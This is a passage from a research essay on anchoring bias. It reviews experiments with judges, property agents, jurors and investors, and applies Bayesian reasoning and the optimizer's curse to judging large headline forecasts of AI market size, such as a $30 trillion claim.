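### Judges and other experts

Courts are a good place to study whether expertise protects people from anchoring, because judges regularly turn mixed evidence into a number. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich ran several experiments with American judges. In one, 116 judges awarded damages, and some of them first read a meritless objection from the defendant that mentioned an amount of money. The anchoring effect was *d* = 0.42. In another, with 82 judges, the anchor was an award from a television court show, and the effect was *d* = 0.69.

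Englich and colleagues studied prison sentencing, and their participants included professional judges. Sentences moved toward the term a prosecutor demanded, and also toward terms suggested by a journalist or a computer science student with no connection to the case. They moved toward the prosecutor's demand even when participants knew it was random. These experiments were small, with 16 to 90 people in each. Bystranowski and colleagues calculated values of *d* for them ranging from 0.16 to 1.58, with the largest coming from a sample of 19.

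Across all the legal studies, the average *d* was 0.58 when researchers compared an anchored group with a control group, and 0.91 when they compared high anchors with low ones. Correcting for publication bias reduced these by about a third, to 0.40 and 0.62. Such corrections are uncertain because they estimate unpublished results and work poorly when the true effect varies between settings.

The participants included 2,177 legal professionals, some of them law students. They anchored slightly less than laypeople, with a *d* of 0.49 against 0.64 in comparisons with control groups and 0.84 against 0.94 in comparisons of high and low anchors, but neither difference was statistically significant. Orr and Guthrie (2006), in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, found much the same in simulated negotiations. The correlation between the anchor and the outcome was about 0.5 overall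 and somewhat lower for professionals, but again the difference was not statistically significant. Researchers have also found anchoring among property agents and financial professionals.

The source of a number seems to matter at least as much as the reader's expertise. Among the legal studies with control groups, the plaintiff's demand had a *d* of 0.82, clearly above the average for all other types of anchor combined. Legal limits on damages also act as anchors and had a larger *d*, 0.99, but from only five results. A defendant's counteroffer had a *d* of only 0.24, though this rests on four results and could be zero. A company that announces the size of its own market is in much the same position as a plaintiff. If the comparison holds, readers who know the source is biased may still move toward its figure, and a critic's lower figure may correct them less than one would hope.

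Knowledge of the particular quantity may protect against anchoring more than professional status does. In the metastudy, people who felt they knew more about a subject anchored less. This finding is correlational, so some other difference between people could explain it, but it makes sense because someone who knows the height of Everest doesn't need an anchor. An expert may know current AI revenue and costs in detail, which should help with an estimate for next year, but still have little firm knowledge of what the technology will be worth in 2040, because nobody has yet seen an economy with transformative AI.

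### Paying for accuracy

There is only weak evidence that paying people to be accurate reduces anchoring, as it should if anchoring came from laziness. Tversky and Kahneman reported that payments for accuracy did not reduce the effect of their wheel of fortune. The students in the keyboard experiment could end up spending their own money, but their digits still influenced their offers.

Across the whole literature, Schley and Weingarten found smaller anchoring effects in studies with incentives. The experimental test in the metastudy found that incentives had little or no effect, and it deserves more weight because other differences between studies are less likely to affect the comparison. The sums in laboratory experiments are small, and an investor with millions at stake can spend weeks on research that participants don't have time to do. Any improvement in the investor's estimate would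 then come from that research, which the investor could do even after starting out anchored.

### Why nobody can pick out the people who anchor

Psychologists have looked for links between how susceptible people are to anchoring and their intelligence, personality or narcissism, with contradictory results. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, suspected that the measurements were at fault and assembled a data set of more than 50,000 anchored estimates to check.

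If susceptibility to anchoring is a stable trait, a person who stays close to the anchor when estimating the length of the Rio Grande should also stay close to it when estimating the number of babies born in the United States each day. Across 41 studies with 9,825 participants, the average correlation between people's susceptibility scores on different questions was about 0.13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. None of the four scoring methods tried produced a much higher correlation.

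The typical study asked six questions. With a correlation of 0.13 between questions, the total score would have a reliability of about 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. A few studies produced consistent scores, but mostly as an artifact of their design. If all the anchors in a study are high, a person who habitually guesses high will look susceptible on every question, even if the anchors had no influence. In the study with the highest correlation, 0.93, participants priced three hotels at once after seeing a single anchor, so their answers were bound to resemble each other.

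This doesn't conflict with a large average effect. An experiment can clearly show that anchors shift a group's estimates without giving a stable ranking of its members by susceptibility, particularly if nearly everyone shifts by a similar amount. Röseler and colleagues consider that possibility and two others, that susceptibility may change from moment to moment or that there may be no such trait. Their data included no estimates by experts, so they could not test whether experts differ more consistently from each other.

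For now, nobody can use a short quiz to find investors or forecasters who are immune to headline numbers.

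## Why does a number pull a judgment, and does an absurdly large one still pull?

Psychologists agree far more about whether anchoring happens than about why. Four explanations have received most of the attention. People may start from the anchor and adjust too little. They may recall facts that fit the anchor. The anchor may change their sense of what counts as a large number. Or they may assume that nobody would mention a number without a reason.

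More than one of these explanations could be right, but they lead to different predictions about figures that are far too high. If people adjust downward until they reach a believable value, they should give about the same estimate after reading $30 trillion as after reading $300 trillion. If they treat a number as a hint from someone who knows the subject, an absurd number should lose its influence.

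### Adjusting too little

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start at the anchor, move toward a better answer and stop too soon. Quattrone and colleagues proposed in 1981 that people stop shortly after they enter the range of values they find plausible, as Chapman and Johnson recount in their review. Suppose a reader thinks the yearly market for AI could be anywhere from $200 billion to $2 trillion. That reader would stop near $2 trillion after starting from $30 trillion, and near $200 billion after starting from $10 billion. The gap between the two estimates should be larger when the plausible range is wider, and Quattrone and colleagues did find stronger anchoring on such questions.

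Epley and Gilovich later described adjustment as a loop in which people check whether a value is plausible, move away from the anchor if it isn't, and check again. Since each step takes time, people who have to answer quickly should end up closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested this prediction in four preregistered experiments with 898 participants (*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, 2025).

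In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that each was shorter than a high anchor (twice its true length) or longer than a low anchor (half its true length). About half of the participants had only two minutes for 30 rivers. The analysis used only the first six so that people under time pressure would still reach them. Under time pressure, estimates for rivers with high anchors were on average 1,629 kilometers longer than those for rivers with low anchors. Without time pressure, the gap was 1,507 kilometers. Chance could easily explain the difference between the two gaps.

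In another of the experiments, 368 people answered three of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions, including one about the top speed of a house cat. Those under time pressure took about 4 seconds to answer, and the others took about 10. Anchoring was strong in both groups and no stronger in the hurried one.

The other two experiments changed how people gave their answers, and ordinary anchoring disappeared. When people marked the distance between two cities on a line, raising the anchor by 100 kilometers lowered their estimates by about 56 kilometers. When people chose between two numbers for how many times the letter *b* appeared in a grid, the anchor had no reliable effect. Across all four experiments, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086.

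Röseler and colleagues found no evidence that people move steadily in one direction away from an anchor, and concluded that psychologists should discard the current version of the adjustment model. The best evidence comes from the experiments on rivers and on Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions, because it is hard to learn what strengthens anchoring from experiments in which it didn't occur. Time pressure might also have made people adjust faster instead of stopping earlier. Röseler and colleagues still think some kind of adjustment model is most promising, perhaps one in which people move away from the anchor and then partly back.

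Anchoring can also occur before people have an estimate to adjust. Jacowitz and Kahneman chose high anchors that only about 15 percent of unanchored people would have exceeded. When they asked other people, who had not yet made an estimate, whether the quantity was higher or lower than the anchor, many more than 15 percent said higher. Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, point out that adjustment therefore can't be necessary for anchoring.

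A related idea is that people avoid adjustments that feel extreme. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) reports seven experiments with 5,279 participants. People were less likely to move a given distance from the anchor when it was close to the maximum allowed. This held even though the experimenters openly used the last digit of each person's phone number to decide what would seem extreme. Cutting $30 trillion to $1 trillion removes 97 percent of it, which may feel extreme even to a reader with good reasons for the cut.

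### Recalling facts that fit

Strack and Mussweiler proposed that the higher-or-lower question affects which facts people recall. To decide whether the river Elbe is longer than some high number, a person considers whether it could be that long, which brings to mind facts that suggest a long river. Those facts are still easy to recall when the person estimates the length. Someone who wonders whether the AI market could reach $30 trillion might likewise think of all the office work AI could do and forget that competition may push down its price.

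This explanation predicts that an anchor will make matching ideas easier to recall. In one of Mussweiler and Strack's experiments, people said whether the average yearly temperature in Germany was higher or lower than 5°C or 20°C. Those given 5°C were quicker to recognize words such as "cold" and "snow", and those given 20°C were quicker with "hot" and "sun". In another experiment, people listed whatever came to mind about the river Elbe. Those given a high anchor listed more thoughts that implied a long river, and those given a low anchor listed more that implied a short one.

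In Chapman and Johnson's 1999 experiments, asking people to think of ways an item differed from the anchor reduced anchoring. Asking them to think of similarities had no effect, as one would expect if people already think of similarities unprompted.

Later researchers had trouble reproducing the effect on memory. Röseler and colleagues regard the theory as falsified, citing failed replications by Harris and colleagues in 2019 and a 2021 paper by Bahník whose title states that anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor. But thinking about differences could reduce anchoring even if the theory is wrong, because any good reason to doubt a number might move people away from it.

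### A changed sense of what is large

Frederick and Mochon argued in *A Scale Distortion Theory of Anchoring* (2012) that an anchor often changes only the number people use to describe a thing, not how they picture it. Someone who has just been thinking about a raccoon's weight may give a lower figure for a giraffe's because several hundred pounds now seems like a lot, even though their idea of the giraffe's size hasn't changed.

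If so, an anchor should affect later answers on the same scale but not related judgments on other scales, and Frederick and Mochon found this pattern. An older experiment by Kahneman and Knetsch, described by Chapman and Johnson, had a similar result. The researchers asked some Toronto residents whether they would pay $25 to clean up some lakes, and asked others about $200. Those who then estimated the average resident's contribution gave a mean of $14 after the low anchor and $36 after the high one. Others instead estimated what percentage of residents would pay $100, and their averages, 24 percent after the low anchor and 29 percent after the high one, did not differ reliably.

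But a changed sense of scale can't explain every anchoring effect. Strack and Mussweiler asked people about the height or width of the Brandenburg Gate. An anchor described as the gate's height shifted estimates of its height much more than estimates of its width, although all the numbers were in meters. If the anchor had only changed people's sense of how long a meter is, it should have affected both similarly.

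An experiment with mock jurors also counts against this explanation. The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?* describes a case in which a woman blamed her ovarian cancer on a birth control pill and sued the health organization that had prescribed it. Jurors who read that she wanted $20,000 were 26.4 percent confident that the organization had caused her illness, compared with 43.9 percent for those who read that she wanted $5 million. If the larger figure had changed only what jurors considered a lot of money, it would not have made them more confident about the cause of a disease.

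If Frederick and Mochon are right, a reader could raise an estimate of the AI market from $500 billion to $2 trillion without expecting AI to do any more work. In a survey that asked only for dollar amounts, this would look like a large change of opinion. Asking the same people what share of office work they expect AI to take over would help show whether their expectations had changed.

### The assumption that a number is relevant

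In ordinary conversation, people mention a number because it is relevant. A participant may reasonably assume the same of an experimenter and treat the anchor as a hint. If this explains anchoring, the effect should disappear when the number is obviously arbitrary.

It doesn't always disappear. Russo and Schoemaker asked people to add 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treat the result as a year, and say whether Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe before or after it. Their estimates of the date still followed the phone numbers, as Chapman and Johnson report. (The correct year is 451.)

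Random numbers had a weaker average effect in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which suggests that assuming a number is relevant may add to anchoring without being its only cause. That assumption could also explain the jurors' views about the cancer, if they took a demand for $5 million as a sign that the woman's lawyers had a strong case. This explanation probably deserves more weight outside the laboratory, where a number like $30 trillion comes from a company with knowledge of its business.

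### Impossible ages and dates

Strack and Mussweiler (1997) asked some people whether Mahatma Gandhi died before or after the age of 9, and others whether he died before or after 140. Hardly anyone would have believed either age was close to the truth, but the average estimates were 50 after the low anchor and 67 after the high one. Dividing the 17-year gap between the estimates by the 131-year gap between the anchors gives an anchoring index of 0.13. Gandhi died at 78, so even the group that saw 140 guessed too low on average.

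They also asked when Albert Einstein first visited the United States. Chapman and Johnson report that the impossible or unlikely anchors of 1215 and 1992 had effects as large as the more believable 1905 and 1939. But the first two dates are 777 years apart, and the second two only 34. If both pairs shifted the estimates by the same number of years, the index for the extreme pair would be about one twenty-third as large. Extreme anchors could therefore be described as just as powerful or far less powerful, depending on the measure.

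Extreme anchors may also work differently. In another of Strack and Mussweiler's experiments, people answered the higher-or-lower question faster when the anchor was extreme, but then took longer to give their own estimate. This suggests that they rejected the anchor without recalling much about the subject. Mussweiler and Strack later proposed that people first move from an impossible number to the nearest value they find plausible, and then recall facts that fit that value. If this is right, making an absurd anchor more extreme should have little further effect.

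Absurd numbers can influence people's estimates even when they have direct experience of what they are estimating. Cheek, Coe-Odess and Schwartz (2015), in *What have I just done?*, asked people how many stairs they had just walked up and how many math problems they had just solved correctly. Anchors influenced both answers, including anchors that were extreme and nonsensical.

### Demands for up to $1 billion

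The most striking test with large sums of money is an experiment by Chapman and Bornstein (1996), which produced the birth control pill result. Bornstein explained in *What determines how juries decide?* that they took a real case and changed the amount the woman asked for. The experiment used 56 mock jurors and four amounts, from $100 to $1 billion. The average awards in the table are rounded figures from William Poundstone's book *Priceless*, as quoted in *Why do people always sue for ludicrous amounts of money?* (2012).

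| Amount requested | Average award | Increase in request | Increase in award |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $990 | – | – |
| $20,000 | $36,000 | 200 times | 36 times |
| $5 million | $440,000 | 250 times | 12 times |
| $1 billion | $490,000 | 200 times | 1.1 times |

The billion-dollar demand produced the highest average award, but it was only $50,000 higher than the average for the $5 million demand. The 56 jurors were divided among four amounts, so each average rests on about 14 people, and a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The experiment also tested no demand between $5 million and $1 billion, so awards might have peaked somewhere in between and then fallen.

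In another experiment, described in Plaintiff Magazine's *The psychology of asking a jury for a damage award*, Marti and Wissler had mock jurors consider requests of $1.5 million, $15 million or $25 million for pain and suffering. The average award was highest after the $15 million request, lower after the $25 million one, and lowest after the $1.5 million one. Jurors apparently saw $25 million as overreaching. The $1 billion request did not backfire this way, but the cases and types of damages were different, and jurors' idea of a reasonable amount probably differed too.

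Research outside the courtroom also suggests that an anchor's influence weakens at the extremes. In *The limits of anchoring*, Chapman and Johnson (1994) asked people for the lowest price at which they would sell a lottery ticket. Some anchors were higher than the largest possible prize, and the highest was 28 times the ticket's expected value (its average payout over many plays). Extreme anchors still influenced the prices, but by less in proportion to their size.

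Wegener, Petty and colleagues (2001) found that extreme anchors could move estimates less than moderate ones did. They drew on research into persuasion, where speakers can lose influence if their position is too far from the audience's. Chapman and Johnson's result is compatible with an effect that keeps growing, but more and more slowly, as the anchor gets larger. This one implies that a communicator who wants to raise people's estimates can choose a number so high that it raises them less than a moderate one would.

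### What the pooled studies settle

Townson (2019), in *The Anchoring Effect*, compared extreme and plausible anchors across published experiments. The average correlation between anchor and estimate was 0.42 in 10 studies with extreme anchors and 0.47 in 17 studies with plausible ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. Because their designs didn't fit the analysis, Townson had to leave out some of the best-known studies, including the Gandhi experiment and a later study by Mussweiler and Strack with anchors of −700 and 900 degrees Celsius.

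The experiment that accompanied *50 Years of Anchoring* is a more direct comparison, because the same researchers varied how extreme the anchors were. It found stronger effects for more extreme anchors. This need not contradict Chapman and Johnson, because a standardized effect size ignores the distance between the anchors. Extreme anchors can push the groups' estimates further apart while having less influence for each dollar or year between the anchors.

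Together, these findings are good evidence that people don't ignore absurd numbers, but the results don't show whether the effect eventually levels off or reverses. To find out, researchers would need to ask many groups the same question, with a larger anchor for each successive group and no anchor for a control group. Most studies in a meta-analysis contribute only one high and one low anchor, so pooling them can't show how the effect changes as anchors grow.

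### Why trillions are hard to judge

An age of 140 is obviously absurd because everyone knows roughly how long people live. Few people have as good a sense of an industry's yearly revenue, especially when the industry barely exists yet, so a reader may not be able to tell whether $30 trillion is an extreme anchor or a plausible one. Even readers who know what a trillion is can have trouble judging how much larger it is than a billion.

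Landy, Silbert and Goldin (2013), in *Estimating Large Numbers*, asked American adults to mark where numbers belong on a line. On a line from a thousand to a billion, a million belongs almost at the left end, only 0.1 percent of the way along. About half of the participants placed numbers roughly where they belonged. Nearly all the others put a million about halfway.

These participants seem to have treated "thousand", "million" and "billion" as evenly spaced steps. They weren't using a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, although a million does belong halfway on one because it is a thousand times a thousand and a thousandth of a billion. They spaced the numbers between a million and a billion evenly, which would put 500 million about 75 percent of the way along the whole line. It belongs at 50 percent on an ordinary scale and 95 percent on a logarithmic one.

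If people extend this habit to larger numbers, $1 trillion and $30 trillion will seem close together, despite the thirtyfold difference. Both are "trillions," and $30 trillion is only about 3 percent of the way from a trillion to a quadrillion, the next step. No one has tested this with estimates of AI's value, so it is only a prediction from the number-line experiment.

The size of an anchoring effect also depends heavily on whether one measures it in dollars or in ratios. Doubling an estimate is the same small move on a logarithmic scale wherever it starts, about 0.3 of a tenfold step, but in dollars it can be trivial or enormous:

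| Change in estimate | Logarithmic change | Change in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $20 million | 0.3 of a tenfold step | $10 million |
| $10 billion to $20 billion | 0.3 of a tenfold step | $10 billion |
| $10 trillion to $20 trillion | 0.3 of a tenfold step | $10 trillion |

Someone who thinks in ratios might consider the last change modest, though it is about a third of annual US output.

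The anchoring index changes just as much. Suppose a reader who would otherwise have estimated the AI market at $300 billion sees the $30 trillion figure and says $3 trillion. In dollars, the estimate has moved 9 percent of the way to the anchor. On a logarithmic scale it has moved halfway, because it rose tenfold and the anchor was a hundred times the original estimate.

The average award from Chapman and Bornstein's jurors was about $489,000 higher for a demand of $1 billion than for one of $100, which gives an index of 0.0005 in dollars and 0.38 on a logarithmic scale. The dollar index suggests almost no anchoring, even though the largest demand produced an average award nearly 500 times that of the smallest. The logarithmic index still shows the effect leveling off, falling from 0.68 between the two smallest demands to 0.02 between the two largest.

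## When is it reasonable to move toward a headline figure?

An anchoring index, whether in dollars or on a logarithmic scale, measures how far people moved toward a number, but not how far they should have moved. Anthropic's executives know their customers and costs better than almost any reader, so their figure is evidence, and moving toward it is a distortion only to the extent that people move further than that evidence justifies.

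### Telling learning from distortion

In an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, people predicted whether students would pass a class, with help from an AI system. The experimenters told them the system was 85 percent accurate, though its real accuracy in the main task was about 60 percent. When the system was wrong, people who saw its predictions did worse than people who worked alone, which Rastogi and colleagues attributed to anchoring. Collins (2025) disagrees in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, arguing that the participants had good reason to trust the system and did much better than people working alone when it was right. Relying on an inaccurate number isn't a bias if the person had no way of knowing it was inaccurate.

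When participants know that an anchor is random, such as a number from a spun wheel, their movement toward it can't be explained as learning. But researchers can't use these anchors to measure how much of the response to an informative figure is learning.

If the true answer is known, researchers can use a control group to test whether an informative figure helped people. If people who saw the figure came closer to the truth than people who didn't, the figure helped on balance, even if they relied on it too much. Nobody can yet run this test on estimates of what AI will be worth in 2040.

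A third method is to keep the number the same and vary what people hear about its source. People who are learning from the number should move further toward it when its source is more reliable. Birnbaum, Wong and Wong (1976) asked people to value used cars from a published price and the opinion of a friend who had examined the car. The friend's opinion had more influence when the friend knew more about cars.

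Experiments closer to the standard anchoring procedure have often failed to find that people move further toward anchors from credible sources. *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* (2016) tested 144 Swedish students with anchors 30 percent above or below the true answer. One group heard that the anchors were random, another that they came from an expert with a good record, and a third heard nothing about them. On general knowledge questions, answers averaged 117 percent of the true value after high anchors and 74 percent after low ones, an anchoring index of about 0.72. The size of the effect did not differ reliably between the three groups.

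Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes a similar result from a test with 112 students. Some read a warning that the person who supplied the anchors was trying to make their answers too high, or too low. Others read that the anchors were random, or that the source might have been trying to influence them in some unspecified way. Anchoring was strong overall, and the warnings had no significant effect on the answers.

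Other researchers have found that the source does matter. The Swedish article cites work by Wegener and colleagues and by Dowd and colleagues in which people gave more weight to anchors from knowledgeable sources. *Anchoring in a Social Context* (Reis, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) reports support for the prediction that people who think others know less than they do anchor less on a number when it is presented as another participant's answer. People can evidently take reliability into account, but a short warning doesn't guarantee that they will.

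### A worked example

Bayes' theorem gives a standard for how far a person should move toward a headline figure. It combines the person's earlier belief, called the prior, with the new evidence, and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain. The inputs below are illustrative, not estimates of the AI market.

Suppose a reader's median estimate of yearly AI revenue at some future date is $1 trillion. The reader's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a base-10 logarithmic scale, where each step is a tenfold change, with a standard deviation of 0.5 steps. The reader therefore sees about a two-thirds chance that the true figure is between $320 billion and $3.2 trillion. A company then claims the figure will be $30 trillion, which is 1.48 steps above the reader's median.

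If the company's errors also follow a bell curve on this scale, the reader should first correct the claim for any usual overstatement, and then move part of the way toward the result:

share of the distance to move = (prior spread)² ÷ [(prior spread)² + (spread of the source's errors)²]

For an unbiased source with a spread of 0.5, the share is 0.25 ÷ 0.50, or one half. Half of 1.48 is 0.74, and 10 to the power of 0.74 is about 5.5, so the new median is about $5.5 trillion. If such sources overstate tenfold on average, correcting for this reduces the claim to $3 trillion, which is 0.48 steps above the prior median. If their spread is also 1.0, the share falls to 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or one fifth, and the median rises by only about 0.1 of a step, to $1.25 trillion.

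| What the reader believes about the source | Corrected claim | Share of distance | New median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, spread 0.5 | $30 trillion | 0.5 | $5.5 trillion |
| Unbiased, spread 1.0 | $30 trillion | 0.2 | $2.0 trillion |
| Overstates tenfold, spread 0.5 | $3 trillion | 0.5 | $1.7 trillion |
| Overstates tenfold, spread 1.0 | $3 trillion | 0.2 | $1.25 trillion |
| Would claim $30 trillion whatever the truth | None | 0 | $1 trillion |

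In the last row, the claim is uninformative because the reader would have heard it anyway, as would happen if every AI company announced a market of about that size before selling shares. The first row favors Anthropic's figure because it treats a total addressable market, which is a ceiling, as an unbiased estimate of actual revenue.

A huge claim can even be a reason to lower an estimate. If companies that make such claims usually overstate a hundredfold, a claim of $30 trillion suggests a true figure of $300 billion, which is below the reader's starting guess.

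Two people can therefore respond very differently to the same claim and both be reasonable. Distortion would show up as a mismatch between a person's answer and their own view of the source. For example, someone who thinks companies overstate tenfold, with a spread of 1.0, but still answers $5.5 trillion has moved too far.

Repetition can also mislead a careful reader. Ten articles about one company's claim are only one piece of evidence. A reader who mistook them for ten independent, unbiased estimates, each with a spread of 0.5, would estimate about $22 trillion instead of $5.5 trillion.

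### The largest of many estimates

A figure can be far too high even if nobody exaggerated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) proves that when decision-makers estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate, they should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased. Choosing the highest estimate favors options that are good, but also options whose value was overestimated by chance.

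*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes an example from a textbook by Peter Norvig and Stuart Russell, who also produced the $13.5 quadrillion estimate. If three options are all worth zero and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average about 0.85. With 30 options, it will average about 2.

The effect is weaker when the options' true values differ, because the best option then tends to have the highest estimate. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler reported that the average disappointment with three options falls from 0.85 to 0.54 standard deviations when their true values are one standard deviation apart. Their original article gave the second figure as 0.22 because of an error in the simulation.

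The same arithmetic applies to published forecasts. Suppose 30 analysts make unbiased estimates of the size of the same market, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. The highest estimate will typically be about two standard deviations too high, which is one full step on that scale, or a factor of ten. Choosing the highest estimate can therefore be enough to produce the tenfold overstatement in the worked example. The published figures for AI measure different things, so nobody can apply this correction to them directly, but the largest figure in any set deserves extra suspicion.

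The largest estimate probably also gets the most attention. Journalists compare each new market claim with the previous record, and McKinsey later repeated only the top of its range for generative AI. But the link between an estimate's size and its publicity is a plausible guess that Smith and Winkler's proof, which is about decisions, doesn't cover.

Companies that run many online experiments have this problem when they use the same results to pick the best version of a product and to estimate how much better it is. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that the overestimate grows as the data get noisier. Like Smith and Winkler, they correct for this by moving the estimates toward a prior, as in the worked example.

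Choosing the prior is difficult. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* argues that such corrections are often unrealistic when people understand their uncertainty poorly, and that it is a mistake to express all uncertainty as precise probabilities. This objection is strong for transformative AI, which has no past cases to supply a prior. Without one, a reader can still conclude that the largest figure is probably too high, but cannot tell by how much.

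### Do people discount interested sources enough?

In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), which Cain's dissertation describes in detail, 147 students either estimated the value of the coins in six jars or advised the estimators. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers were paid more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed too high. In one of the two groups with this conflict of interest, a note in large bold type on the advice form disclosed it.

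| | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Advice with a disclosed conflict was almost $8 higher than advice without a conflict, but estimators discounted it by only about $4 more. Disclosure also seems to have made advisers exaggerate more. Cain suggests the advisers were compensating for the expected discount, or felt free to exaggerate because the estimators had been warned.

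The jars were worth $18.16 on average, so the average estimate after disclosure was almost exactly right. This was partly luck, because the inflated advice offset the students' tendency to guess too low. Individual estimates were nevertheless further from the truth because they were more scattered.

Cain and colleagues then ran a version with 261 people using house prices, which participants could judge better. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested about $236,000 when the conflict was hidden and $255,000 when it was disclosed. This time, disclosure led people to discount the advice significantly more. But in a 2019 direct replication of a later article, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure changed how much people discounted advice.

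In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that laboratory results on disclosure conflict. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Real advisers may believe what they say, and so may executives who announce a $30 trillion market.

Evidence from the stock market suggests that professionals discount analysts' recommendations more than small investors do. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, examined trades on the New York Stock Exchange from 1993 to 2002. Analysts have reasons to be too positive, especially when their own bank is helping the company sell shares, and only 4.5 percent of their recommendations were negative. Large traders did not buy more than usual after a "buy" recommendation, and they sold after a "hold".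 Small traders took the recommendations literally, buying after a "buy" and doing nothing unusual after a "hold". They also reacted the same way whether or not the analyst's bank was helping to sell the shares, and lost money as a result.

The study inferred who was trading from the size of each trade, and the recommendations it examined were words rather than dollar figures, so it doesn't demonstrate anchoring. But it does support the venture capitalist Alex Brunicki's guess that small investors are more likely than professionals to take Anthropic's market figure at face value.

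### When a large figure is too low

A reader who dismissed every large number from an interested source would have badly misjudged Anthropic's revenue in 2026. *Coatue Projected $1.995 Trillion Valuation for Anthropic in 2030* (Newcomer, 2026) reports that the investment firm Coatue showed prospective investors its projections for the company in January. Coatue had a strong incentive to be optimistic, and it co-led a $30 billion investment in Anthropic the next month. It expected Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) to reach $30 billion by the end of 2026.

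The run rate had been about $9 billion at the end of 2025, so Coatue was predicting it would more than triple. It had passed $30 billion by April and $65 billion by the end of July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). Anthropic's own forecast was also too low. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reported that the company had told investors to expect more than $50 billion by then.

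Actual revenue has also exceeded the forecast. Coatue projected $18 billion for all of 2026, but Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months. Coatue projected $200 billion for 2031, and by August Anthropic was projecting roughly that amount for 2028. A reader who had assumed a tenfold overstatement would have cut the $30 billion forecast to $3 billion, a third of what Anthropic was already earning.

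People often give good advice too little weight. Collins reanalyzed an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues in which some participants could change ten of a statistical model's forecasts. On average, their changes made the forecasts less accurate. Many forecasters have also underestimated AI's progress.

Still, Coatue's forecast only weakly supports the $30 trillion figure. Investors could check the forecast within months because it had a date and a definition, whereas a total addressable market has no deadline. Anthropic is also a selected case, since it attracts attention partly because it grew so fast. Brunicki told Nolan that many AI startups now valued in the billions will end up worth nothing. Those startups' early projections will probably get less attention.

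Past growth can also be a misleading anchor. In February 2026, Anthropic's revenue run rate was $14 billion after years of roughly tenfold growth, and Walker (2026) asked in *Anthropic Revenue Hit 14 Billion Run Rate by February 2026* whether it would reach $150 billion by January 2027. Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates that the run rate was $80 billion at the end of October. To reach $150 billion, it would have to nearly double in three months, after rising by about a quarter in the previous three.

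Quarterly revenue growth also slowed, from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, when revenue reached $17 billion, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Someone who assumed in July that the second quarter's growth rate would continue would have expected about $28 billion.

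## Do extreme figures change what investors pay?

Investors have a strong reason to resist inflated numbers, because believing one can lose them money. Nobody can run the same share offering twice, once with a trillion-dollar market claim and once without, so the best-controlled evidence on prices comes from studies of houses and negotiations. Stock market data are more directly relevant but leave more room for explanations other than anchoring.

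### Property agents and asking prices

In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale tested whether professionals could ignore a listing price. They had 21 real estate agents and 48 business students in Tucson, Arizona, tour a house and estimate its value. Everyone received the same information about the house except the listing price, which was 4 or 12 percent above or below an independent appraisal of $74,900.

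Agents who saw the lowest listing price, $65,900, valued the house at $67,811 on average, while those who saw the highest, $83,900, valued it at $75,190. The anchoring index is the $7,379 difference in valuations divided by the $18,000 difference in listing prices, or 0.41, slightly below the students' 0.48. Each average comes from only about five agents, but valuations also rose with the listing price in a second experiment with 47 agents and a more expensive house.

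The agents claimed the asking price was uninformative, as Baker, Pan and Wurgler (2012) note in *The effect of reference point prices on mergers and acquisitions*. Sellers know their houses, so an asking price usually carries some information, and the agents may have had good reason to let it influence them. But their denials suggest they didn't realize how much it did.

Later studies of property professionals had similar results. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* reports an anchoring index of 0.67 for agents. *Expert property negotiators and pricing information, revisited* (Black, 1997) found that experienced negotiators often gave little weight to hard-to-interpret pricing information and based their expectations on the seller's asking price.

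These are estimates and expectations, not purchases. In an analysis of more than 14,000 home sales, higher asking prices also led to higher sale prices, but only slightly. Asking 10 to 20 percent too much raised the price of an average home by $117 to $163. Buyers can compare houses and walk away, so an index of 0.41 for professional opinions may be a poor guide to market prices.

### Opening offers in negotiations

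In *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues pooled 374 results from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. The correlation between the opening offer and the final price was 0.62. Ambitious opening offers also led to better deals for the person making them than moderate offers did (Hedges' *g* = 1.14).

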